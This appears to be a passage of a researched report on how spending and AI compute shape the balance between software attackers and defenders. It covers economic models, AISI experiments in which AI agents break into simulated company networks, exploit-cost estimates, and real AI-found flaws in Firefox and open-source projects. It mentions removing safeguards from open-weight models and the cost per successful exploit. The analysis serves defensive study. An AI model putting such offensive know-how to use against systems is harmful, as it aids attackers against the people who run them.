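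*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a more general version. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the proof applies to any fixed list of N possible attacks. It assumes that each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding each unrepaired attack, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them. The chance that any attack remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. If ε is 1%, 1,152 rounds are enough to remove all of a thousand attacks with 99% confidence, and 1,843 rounds are enough for a million.

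The guarantee changes when the list keeps growing, as it does when developers add features. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender can still close each attack eventually, but there may always be another one open. One open attack is enough for a persistent attacker. Anderson describes a similar stalemate for ordinary software, in which each release adds enough new code to cancel the reliability gained from fixing the last one.

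A defender must also be able to find the hardest flaw with its own methods. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that repeated searching eventually finds every flaw unless the method has exactly zero chance of finding some of them. It then constructs two cases that a searcher could easily confuse. In both, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average, and the results of any two attempts are equally correlated. After five attempts, the searcher has found 35% of the flaws in the first case and 34% in the second. With unlimited attempts, it finds all of them in the first case but never more than 53% in the second.

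Defenders can also reduce b, the number of flaws at each level of difficulty. The expected number of missed flaws falls in the same proportion, but the spending needed for a given level of safety falls much faster. With b at 0.75, holding the expected number of missed flaws to 0.1 took ten times the attacker's budget. If hardening removes 90% of the flaws at every level of difficulty, the same target takes about two thirds of the attacker's budget. If hardening removes 99%, the attacker can outspend the defender ten thousand to one before the expected number reaches 0.1. The defender's spending is still proportional to the attacker's, but the constant is so small that a poor defender can afford it.

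Anderson considered a similar change in his own example and thought it made little difference. If only 1% of the million bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers to find one of them in a year, which is still far less effort than Brian needs. The two models give different results because they differ on how the number of flaws the attacker finds grows with effort. When all flaws are equally hard to find, a hundred times the effort finds a hundred times as many, so Paddy can make up for the change by adding volunteers. When difficulty varies, each further flaw multiplies the total effort needed by a fixed factor, and the attacker soon runs out of money. The ten-thousand-to-one figure therefore depends on the logarithm holding over a much wider range than any experiment has covered, and on hardening removing difficult flaws as thoroughly as easy ones. If the attacker has to get through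 several barriers in turn, it needs a flaw that the defender missed in each, which lowers its chances further.

Anderson's other two escapes both reduce the number of flaws. If half of the serious bugs are of one type, a new compiler might remove that half at once, and if the security-critical part of a system is small enough, testers can find every bug in it. Majumdar and Chavan's model shows how much testing a shared fix can save. Suppose a program is open to a thousand attacks, and each round of testing hits one of them at random. If each repair closes only one attack, closing them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of a hundred, and one repair closes a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds.

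Flaws of a common type can also help attackers. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had been in use for about 20 years, with little outside scrutiny, when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. So many more attacks followed that, in Anderson's judgment, the technology became largely ineffective.

### Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

AI may raise both sides' ability to search at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask whom this would favor. In their model a system has N flaws, and each side measures its effort by the number it expects to find. The finds are random and unrelated, no new flaws appear, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. The expected number of zero-days in the attacker's hands is then:

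E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker holds 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. Equal increases in effort help the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but later help the defender, because few flaws remain that the defender hasn't found. To keep the attacker to a single zero-day, the defender must find five flaws when the attacker finds two, eight when the attacker finds five, and nine when the attacker finds all ten. The defender's effort therefore levels off, and the race eventually ends.

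This result is consistent with the logarithmic formula, in which equal growth leaves A/D unchanged and helps neither side, if flaws have both an easiest and a hardest level. Suppose a program's flaws range from those triggered by one in a thousand inputs to those triggered by one in a billion, with an expected 0.75 flaws for each doubling of difficulty. If each side runs 100 inputs, the attacker expects to hold only 0.1 flaws that the defender has missed, because both sides have missed most of even the easy ones. The figure rises to 0.75 by ten thousand inputs each and stays near that level up to ten million. It then falls to 0.18 at a billion and to almost nothing at ten billion.

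The attacker therefore gains at first because there is a limit to how easy flaws can be to find, and the defender gains later because there is a limit to how hard they can be to find. Between those limits, only the ratio of the two sides' spending matters, which in this example holds across a thousandfold range of budgets. A defender in the middle of that range would see no sign that it would eventually benefit if both sides spent more.

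Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops leaves no gap in its line. They do not expect it in missile defense, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship cannot fill the sky with them. Doubling both sides' missiles therefore doubles the expected number of hits. For software, the equivalent of filling the sky is finding nearly every flaw faster than developers add new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that the fall in the model applies only if companies invest in defense, because if defenders spend nothing, even a small attack budget gives the attacker an advantage.

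How often attackers and defenders find the same flaws may matter more than either side's budget. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searchers do now, which would favor defenders. If the two sides' methods led them to entirely different flaws, no amount of searching by the defender would remove any flaw the attacker could find.

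The overlap that researchers have measured depends heavily on the period. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites data from the American research institute RAND showing that another party had found the same flaw in under 1% of cases after 90 days and in about 40% after fourteen years. RAND attributes the low rates partly to attackers and defenders looking for different flaws with different techniques. Under the logarithmic formula, a defender that had put in as much effort as the attacker would find about 41% of the attacker's secret flaws by doubling its total effort. The fourteen-year figure could therefore come from a defender that searched in the same way and doubled its effort, or from one that did far more work with a different method.

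### Attackers who stop when attacking no longer pays

The models so far treat the attacker's budget as fixed, but criminals choose how much to spend. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to how fast to find flaws and how fast to repair the damage after a break-in. The attacker sees these choices and then decides how hard to search.

For a single flaw, the game starts with a race. If the defender finds it at an average rate λD and the attacker at a rate λA, the defender gets there first with this probability:

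λD / (λD + λA)

Two equally fast searchers are each first to find a flaw half the time, and a defender who wants to be first 99% of the time must be 99 times as fast as the attacker. This problem remains even if the number of flaws is finite, because the attacker may find and use one before the defender has found them all. The defender can avoid the race only by searching the code before it is released.

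Winning the race is worth something to the attacker only for as long as the break-in lasts. Majumdar and Chavan show that it gives up entirely when

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, and μ is the rate at which it repairs the system after a break-in. The attacker gains v for each day of access. Each unit of search effort costs the attacker c and raises its rate of discovery by r. Suppose access is worth $1,000 a day, and $100 of effort adds one percentage point to the attacker's daily chance of finding the flaw. A defender who takes an average of ten days to find such a flaw and one day to remove an intruder is just fast enough to make the attack unprofitable.

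The attacker's wealth does not appear in the condition, because a rich criminal has no more reason than a poor one to spend $100 to gain $90. There is therefore a limit to what a defender must spend to deter profit-seeking attackers, and it depends on the target's value. If the defender can buy both faster discovery and faster repair, the cheapest combination that deters the attacker costs 2√(κηθ), minus the value of what the defender already has. Here κ and η are the prices of one more unit of discovery and repair, and θ is v × r / c. A target that becomes four times as valuable therefore costs about twice as much to protect. If AI makes searching ten times cheaper for both sides, θ rises tenfold and κ falls tenfold, so 2√(κηθ) does not change.

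Deterrence can still cost more than it is worth. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical cases, the defender does best by paying for more discovery and repair while accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in. In another, investing in repair as well as discovery leaves the chance of a break-in at 58% but cuts the break-in's expected duration by more than half. A state that wants military secrets may also value access so highly that no realistic defense makes the attack unprofitable.

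Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative and did not fit them to attack data. In such models, the choice of parameters can decide the outcome. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* models a race between criminals and researchers who report flaws for rewards, to test whether measures against spam reports hurt software vendors. With the initial value for the criminals' gain, criminals won most of the modeled races, although real attackers exploit only a few percent of disclosed vulnerabilities. With a more plausible value, the model showed the measures helping vendors instead of hurting them.

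Defenders must also split their budget between finding flaws and patching them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue that defenders must discover and then patch, while attackers keep arriving and drawing in others. If the attackers multiply fast enough, the number of exploits grows without limit. With a fixed defense budget, balancing discovery and patching minimizes the number of exploits and lets the system withstand faster growth in attackers. A defender that buys more AI searching without patching faster may just have more known flaws waiting to be patched.

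### When attack spending wears down the defense

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, is less optimistic about defense. He uses a contest model, in which the chance of a break-in is the attacker's strength divided by the combined strength of both sides:

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

Here a and d are the two sides' investments in AI, q₀ is the chance of a break-in without those investments, and s measures how much useful information the defender's systems receive. Attack spending makes attacks stronger, by raising h(a), and makes each unit of defense less effective, by lowering δ(a). For example, if a defender becomes good at detecting intruders, the attacker invests in avoiding detection. The attacker gains more from weakening a larger defense, so up to a point, defensive spending encourages more attack spending.

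Under this formula, keeping the chance of a break-in at q₀ requires d = (h(a) − 1) / (δ(a)s), which can grow faster than a. For example, if h(a) = √(1 + a), δ(a) = 1/(1 + a) and s = 1, then raising a from 3 to 15 raises the required d from 4 to 48. But Bono measures a and d as intensities of AI use and does not specify how many dollars each unit costs.

Bono proves that even this race ends under certain conditions if both sides care about cost. Each side stops raising its investment when further spending would cost more than it gains, so the two investments settle at the same pair of levels wherever they start. If attacks wear down defenses too quickly, there may be more than one such pair. Even after the investments settle, they may be expensive and leave the defender with a high chance of a break-in.

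The pessimism comes from assuming that defenses lose value as attackers adapt. This is plausible for detection systems, which attackers can learn to evade, but less so for repairs, because a flaw that the maker has removed stays removed however much the attacker spends. Bono replies that defenders can reduce the problem by attacking their own systems to find flaws, but cannot end it, because they must turn each discovery into a safe change across many systems without interrupting service.

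In Bono's model, a defender that spreads its effort across more and more systems eventually has almost no protection on each. The number of systems stops mattering if warnings from one are fully useful for detecting attacks on all the others. Bono suggests that companies will spend too little on sharing warnings, because no single company can see attacks on everyone else, and too much on private defenses that only divert attackers to other companies. This is an economic argument, which he has not derived from a model with many defenders.

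### What is worth spending and what is needed

A well-known 2002 paper in security economics by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb models a company that can lower its chance of a break-in by spending on security. For the kinds of risk they considered, the company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it expects without the investment. A hospital that expects to lose $10 million should therefore spend at most about $3.7 million.

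The bound limits what is worth spending, whereas D(A) is what the hospital needs to spend to stay safe. If D(A) is $20 million, the hospital would still be unsafe after spending $3.7 million, and the bound implies that it should accept the risk. Gordon and Loeb also treat the attacker as a fixed hazard. Bono shows that an attacker who responds to the defender's choices changes the relation between spending and risk, and can raise the best level of investment. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* likewise warns against applying such bounds unchanged to a different decision problem.

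Some of the money one side spends on finding flaws may also help the other. In *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia model two rival states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can report it, which protects both states, or keep it for an attack. Holding a flaw that the rival lacks is worth 1, and each state suffers harm δ from ordinary crime if the flaw is left open. If the two are equally skilled, both keep their flaws whenever δ is below one third. Above that, at least one reports, and when skills differ it tends to be the less skilled state. Both report only if the harm from crime is as large as the military advantage.

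Anderson described the same temptation in 2001. An American agency that found a flaw in Windows could report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep it secret and spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. In the spending-race formula, a government that keeps the flaws it finds secret moves its search budget from D (defenders) to A (attackers).

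## Experiments that vary how much computing an AI system may use

AI agents search differently from fuzzers, so more computing might not help them in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has studied this by giving agents larger and larger token budgets, which limit how much text an agent may read and write in one attempt.

### What a larger budget buys

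AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that the institute ran with Irregular, which also evaluates AI models. The tasks were self-contained puzzles in which an agent had to find and use a weakness in a small system. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, and the agent summarized older parts of its record to keep working. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

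A fivefold increase is about 2.3 doublings, so each doubling in that range made roughly another 3.5% of the tasks solvable. If the trend continued, the next 8% would take 250 million tokens per attempt, and the 8% after that 1.25 billion. The runs cost only about $10 on average and under $60 at most. But there is little evidence at the top of the range. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists 71 puzzles in the suite, with five attempts at each, so 8% is only about six puzzles.

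The agents also learned at once whether an answer was right. An attacker breaking into a machine gets the same immediate confirmation, but someone searching a program for unknown flaws cannot know whether any are left.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests why the curve rises so steadily. Across 78 hacking puzzles and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a minute of human work and millions for an hour, and would need billions for a week. The puzzles range from minutes to many hours of human work, so each larger budget lets agents solve more of them. Fuzzing similarly produces a logarithmic curve because the flaws' probabilities of being found span many orders of magnitude.

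The returns look better when measured in hours of human work. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks they could complete 80% of the time from about two hours to 14. A 20-fold increase in the budget made the tasks seven times as long, far more than logarithmic growth would suggest. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026.

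To test AI systems on longer attacks, AISI built simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with "no observed plateau". The choice of model mattered more. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8.

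### Breunig's argument and the shape of the curve

Breunig wrote *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* in April 2026 in response to the results for The Last Ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had just become the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and he saw no diminishing returns in any of the models at 100 million tokens. He concluded that to harden a system, its defenders must spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them. He expects software teams to add a final stage in which agents search for exploits until the budget runs out. The title refers to cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, where computers compete by making enormous numbers of guesses and the owner of the most computing power usually wins.

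Returns were diminishing even though performance did not plateau. AISI's charts show tokens on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the budget by ten. A straight line on such a chart never levels off, but each further gain of the same size requires ten times as many tokens as the one before.

Suppose a model averages 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 59% more, or 15.6, with 100 million. The extra 5.8 steps take 90 million more tokens. If each further tenfold increase also added 5.8 steps, the next 5.8 would take another 900 million tokens, and averaging all 32 would take nearly 70 billion. Mythos Preview, a better model, sometimes completed all 32 steps within 100 million tokens, about 1/700 of that budget.

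The Last Ones tests whether an agent can string together known kinds of weakness, so the line does not describe the discovery of flaws. AISI planted the weaknesses, gave the agent its initial foothold, and left the network without active defenders. A defender who repaired one necessary link in the chain would block that route, however many tokens the attacker had left. If the line did describe discovery, Breunig's rule would be too lenient, because under the logarithmic formula a defender needs a large multiple of the attacker's budget.

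None of these experiments varied the defender's budget either. They show what an attacker gains by spending more against a fixed target, but Breunig's claim is about a target that defenders have searched with the same tools.

### The latest results

AISI has since tested newer models on a much harder network, Zero Energy, which it spent five months designing and building with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many of the standard recommendations for defending a company. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's two newest models broke into it even though it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

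| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 each |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened, no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
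| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median cost per successful run of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

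This is closer to discovery than The Last Ones was, because the agents found routes that the builders had not intended. It is also evidence against the idea that good practice is enough to stop an attacker with a few hundred dollars. The conditions favored the attacker, though. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's safeguards against hacking were off. The builders also had not used the defense Breunig recommends, which is to send an equally capable agent through the network first and close the routes it finds.

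### What an attempt really costs

Breunig put the price of one Mythos Preview attempt at $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten. That is $125 per million tokens, far more than comparable runs have cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or 85 cents per million. *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* (Paganini, 2026) describes a working Chrome exploit that took 2.33 billion tokens to develop, mostly from Opus 4.6, at about 98 cents per million.

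Breunig may have priced every token at the rate for text the model writes. Most tokens in a long run are text the model rereads at each step, and AI companies usually charge much less for those. Even if Mythos Preview cost ten times as much per token as Opus, an attempt would cost about $850. The GPT-6.2 Astra runs, on a harder network, cost less than that.

His argument depends on the ratio between two budgets, so it still holds if the price falls for both sides. But a lower price changes who can take part. Few small organizations could pay $125,000 to test one network, but many could pay $850, as could an ordinary criminal.

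Breunig also says that the market value of an exploit sets the cost. If he is right, the defender's spending has a limit against attackers who want money, as in Majumdar and Chavan's model, and the race is endless only against attackers who do not care about profit.

An attacker also has reason to cut an attempt short. Irregular recommends measuring the cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the budget per attempt is tiny, this cost is very high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or taken a hopeless path. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. Once the cost per success starts rising, new attempts produce more successes for the same money than longer ones.

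### Sanfilippo's reply: ability sets the limit

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, rejects the comparison between vulnerability discovery and proof of work. Someone guessing numbers for a cryptocurrency is certain to succeed eventually, so more computing always helps. A model that reads the same code repeatedly explores different lines of thought, but Sanfilippo argues that the useful ones run out, after which the model's intelligence is the limit and more attempts add nothing.

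Sanfilippo's example is the OpenBSD flaw, where a missing check is harmful only when combined with an overflow in the comparison of sequence numbers. He tried weak models himself, including OpenAI's freely available GPT OSS 120B. They often reported the missing check or the overflow but did not identify how the two combined. He thinks they were matching familiar patterns and would have flagged harmless code too. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report a bug, because they raised fewer false alarms but still could not find the real problem. He concludes that better models and earlier access to them, rather than the number of processors, will decide who wins.

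The disagreement can be put into one formula. Pick a flaw at random and let Θ be the chance that a single attempt finds it. If the attempts on a given flaw are independent, then coverage, the expected share of flaws found at least once in n attempts, is

Cₙ = 1 − E[(1 − Θ)ⁿ]

where E is the average over all the flaws. As n grows, every flaw with some chance of discovery is eventually found, and coverage approaches

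1 − P(Θ = 0)

If a model has no chance of finding 20% of the flaws, its coverage can never exceed 80%. Sanfilippo claims that P(Θ = 0), the share of flaws a model has no chance of finding, is large for weak models. Breunig's picture of an endless lottery holds only if flaws always have some chance of being found.

Sanfilippo's version is more hopeful for defenders. Once a defender has found and fixed everything the attacker's model can find, the attacker gains nothing from more tokens. If the software does not change, the defender therefore pays a fixed sum for that generation of models. The defender has to pay again when a better model appears, and a defender who gets the new model late may lose to a poorer attacker who got it first.

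Experiments cannot settle whether the cap exists, just as a fuzzing curve cannot reveal a group of very hard bugs early in the search. If 50 flaws each have a one-in-a-million chance of being found per attempt, a researcher who makes 1,000 attempts at each has only about a 5% chance of finding any of them. The results will usually look the same as if the model could never find them. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that, for any fixed number of attempts, a small enough chance of success is practically indistinguishable from none.

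The distinction matters less to someone with a finite budget. At $10 per attempt, a one-in-a-million chance of success means an average bill of $10 million per flaw, and most attackers would treat such a flaw as out of reach. When the chance is low but not that low, the price of each attempt determines whether repetition is worthwhile. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the example of a strong model that succeeds 10% of the time and a weak one that succeeds 2% of the time. To be 95% sure of success, a searcher needs 29 attempts with the strong model or 149 with the weak one. If the weak model costs a tenth as much per attempt, the search costs about half as much as with the strong model. If it costs 1.6 times as much per attempt, perhaps because it wastes tokens, the search costs about eight times as much.

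### Many weak models against one strong one

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested very small models, each with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on a 550-line program with nine planted flaws. Seven agents with different roles worked alongside conventional tools: a pattern matcher for suspicious code, a fuzzer with hand-made starting inputs, and a detector for memory errors. They found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, the models on their own pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and triggered none of the flaws.

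Nearly all of the system's success came from the conventional tools, which the researchers had adjusted against the same nine flaws over five versions. Without those tools, adding more small models did not make up for the models' weakness, as Sanfilippo would predict. But Riegler and colleagues did not test a larger model on the same program, so their experiment cannot show how much a strong model would have gained. They also cite AgentFlow, which found ten unknown flaws in a widely used browser with an open-weight model. AgentFlow ran on 192 graphics processors for seven days and kept improving the software around the model. A searcher can therefore find flaws by using computing to improve its method as well as to repeat it.

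Anthropic researchers tested six of the company's models on 18 vulnerabilities that already had patches, giving each model three tries per vulnerability to write an input that triggered it. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on two, Opus 4.8 on eleven and Mythos Preview on fourteen. Mythos Preview thus triggered seven times as many as Opus 4.5 with the same number of tries. Three tries are too few to tell whether Opus 4.5 was unable to trigger the rest or only had a low chance of doing so.

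Weaker models can find bugs that the strongest one misses. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) let five models search eleven real programs for 12 hours each, starting from inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours. The best model found seven confirmed bugs, but the five together found thirteen different ones. Two of the additional bugs were in SQLite, where only the model ranked third by code coverage found any. Only five of the models' 18 finds were repeats.

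With overlap this low, an attacker using a different model, even a weaker one, may find flaws that a defender relying on one model missed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the best model had only a fifth of the group's total time. Many of these bugs may also not be usable in an attack.

Raising a single model's reasoning effort helped less predictably. Shi and colleagues also asked agents to produce an input that reached a chosen piece of code. When the agents could check how close they were, raising the reasoning effort of one model, GLM-5.1, from low to high increased its success rate from 25% to 38%. Without that feedback, it succeeded on 6.7% of the tasks at low effort, 3.3% at medium and 18.3% at high. AISI likewise expects extra computing to help most where an agent can test its own work. On a set of medical questions, where agents could not test their answers, every model stopped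 improving within its usual budget.

### The same result gets cheaper

Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* compares the cost of using different AI models to look for a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best model of eight months earlier used 25 hours and $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a newer model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI-powered searches for vulnerabilities, and its figures cover a single flaw that the testers already knew was there. The cost of a real search would also include examining code where there is nothing to find.

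As the price of searching falls, a defender's past searches give it less of an advantage. Under the logarithmic discovery curve, each side's results depend on how much it has searched, regardless of what it paid. If a defender spent $10,000 on a search and the price then fell tenfold, an attacker could match it for $1,000. As prices fell, an attacker would catch up with a defender who searched once and stopped, even without increasing its budget. The defender can also search at the lower price, but it has to keep searching to stay ahead.

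Attackers do not always have the newest models. The companies that make the strongest models can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5.

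The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost an estimated $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The DeepSeek attempts are better value if each has more than about a seventieth of Opus's chance of success, but extra attempts don't help if that chance is zero.

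The lag gives defenders a few months to search for vulnerabilities with models that attackers can't freely use. They benefit only if they get access to those models and install fixes before open-weight models catch up. AISI warns that the gap it measured does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Experiments priced for both sides

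A few benchmarks put a dollar value on both attack and defense. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 25 real software projects and 40 vulnerabilities for which the projects had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Agents had to find a flaw, write an exploit for a flaw described to them, or repair it. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Three agents built by the researchers had closer repair and exploit rates, repairing 45% to 60% of the flaws and exploiting 40% to 67.5%.

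These models are long out of date, and the tasks favored repair. In one task, the agent only had to add a condition to a database command so that users could no longer delete each other's projects. A repair counted if it blocked the researchers' own exploit and left the software working, even if a different exploit might have bypassed it. The test did not include installing the fix on customers' machines.

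The result is the opposite for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. A successful exploit usually takes the money immediately and permanently. In *CyberChainBench* (2026), the best configuration for repair, using Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 22.6% on easy cases and 11.1% on hard ones, while the best models for exploits scored above 25% even on the hard cases. Spending more did not reliably raise exploit scores. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at $0.37 per case, Opus 4.7 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.2% at $14.92.

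Such figures can be used to estimate when an attack is profitable. *Failure got cheap* restates a formula that Carlini and others proposed in 2025: the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. When that cost falls sharply, attackers can profit from targets that were once not worth attacking.

Suppose one smart contract in a thousand has a flaw that an agent could exploit, and that the agent's exploit score on the benchmark equals its chance of success. An attacker who scans contracts with Opus 4.7 would then spend $4.45 / (0.001 × 0.423), or about $10,500, per successful exploit. With DeepSeek V4, the attacker would spend about $1,000. In either case, the attacker breaks even if the average vulnerable contract holds that much money.

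A researcher who scans the same contracts for rewards has the same costs as an attacker but collects only a fraction of the money at risk. If the reward is 10%, the researcher breaks even on contracts worth $105,000 with Opus 4.7 and $10,000 with DeepSeek V4. Contracts worth less than that, but more than the attacker's break-even point, attract attackers but not researchers. This gap comes from the size of the reward and would remain at any price of computing.

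The owner of a contract gains more from finding a flaw than a bounty hunter does, because the owner can save the whole amount at risk. Searching is therefore worth the cost for the owner at about the same contract value as for an attacker, provided that someone would otherwise have exploited the flaw and that the repair works. If the owner relied on an agent that repairs only about one flaw in five, the break-even value would be roughly five times higher.

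All these thresholds depend on success rates that may not carry over to real targets. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that agents scored 61.1% on a curated set of smart-contract tasks but produced no profitable exploit in 110 attempts on 22 real incidents. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, an attacker paying $4.45 per attempt would need about $165,000 per vulnerable contract, instead of $10,500, to break even. However, the attempts were not fully independent because several agents tried the same incidents. Newer models may also already do better.

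## What AI systems have found in deployed software, and what finding and fixing cost

Since 2024, AI companies, software makers and universities have also searched software in real use, where the number of flaws isn't known beforehand. Google's agent Big Sleep reported zero-days that year. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source projects. The organizers had planted flaws for the contest, but *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the finals in August 2025 the systems had also found 18 zero-days in software in real use. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 50,000 sources, concludes that by October 2025 agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human help.

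The campaigns of 2026 have been far larger.

| Target | Model | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 112 | 22 vulnerabilities, 90 other bugs | All 22 |
| Firefox 150, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 271 | 271 | 271 |
| 680 open-source projects (Anthropic, to 2 November) | Mythos Preview and other Claude models | 5,087 | 94.2% of the 6,376 that outside firms checked | 629 (12%) |
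| 41 open-source projects (OpenAI's Daybreak) | GPT-5.5-Cyber and others | 858 | No share given | 143 fixes accepted (17%) |
| Linux kernel (Bajaj and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 with a fuzzer | About 200 crashes | More than 20 with CVE numbers so far | Reporting continues |
| Firefox, autumn | GPT-6 Cyber | 81 | 81, all rated high by Mozilla | Fixes under way by November |

A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The counts are hard to compare because Mozilla counted flaws it had fixed, Anthropic counted reports it had sent, and OpenAI counted issues that still needed validation.

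### Firefox, from scan to fix

Mozilla's campaign began when Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for flaws in the part of its Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, and then in the rest of the browser. They sent 112 reports in two weeks, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The reports included small test cases that reproduced each failure, so engineers could confirm the first ones quickly and began adding fixes within hours, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*.

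Mozilla then built its own search system on top of the machines it already used for fuzzing. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes roughly these steps:

1. Engineers choose files and functions to search, partly by judgment and partly from automated signals.
2. Many virtual machines run in parallel, each with an agent that looks for a bug in one file.
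3. The agent writes a test case and runs it. If the bug does not appear, the system discards the suspicion.
4. The team removes duplicates of known bugs and rates the rest by severity.
5. Engineers write a fix, review it and test it, and release managers schedule it for an update.

Once this system existed, switching to a better model was trivial, but the work in the last two steps grew with every find. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code, and the team worked long days for months. Mozilla doesn't report the computing bill or the hours spent on each step. If 100 people had each worked full-time on this for a month, each fix would have taken about five person-days. The true figure is likely lower, because many of them probably wrote only a patch or two, but most software projects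 don't have 100 engineers.

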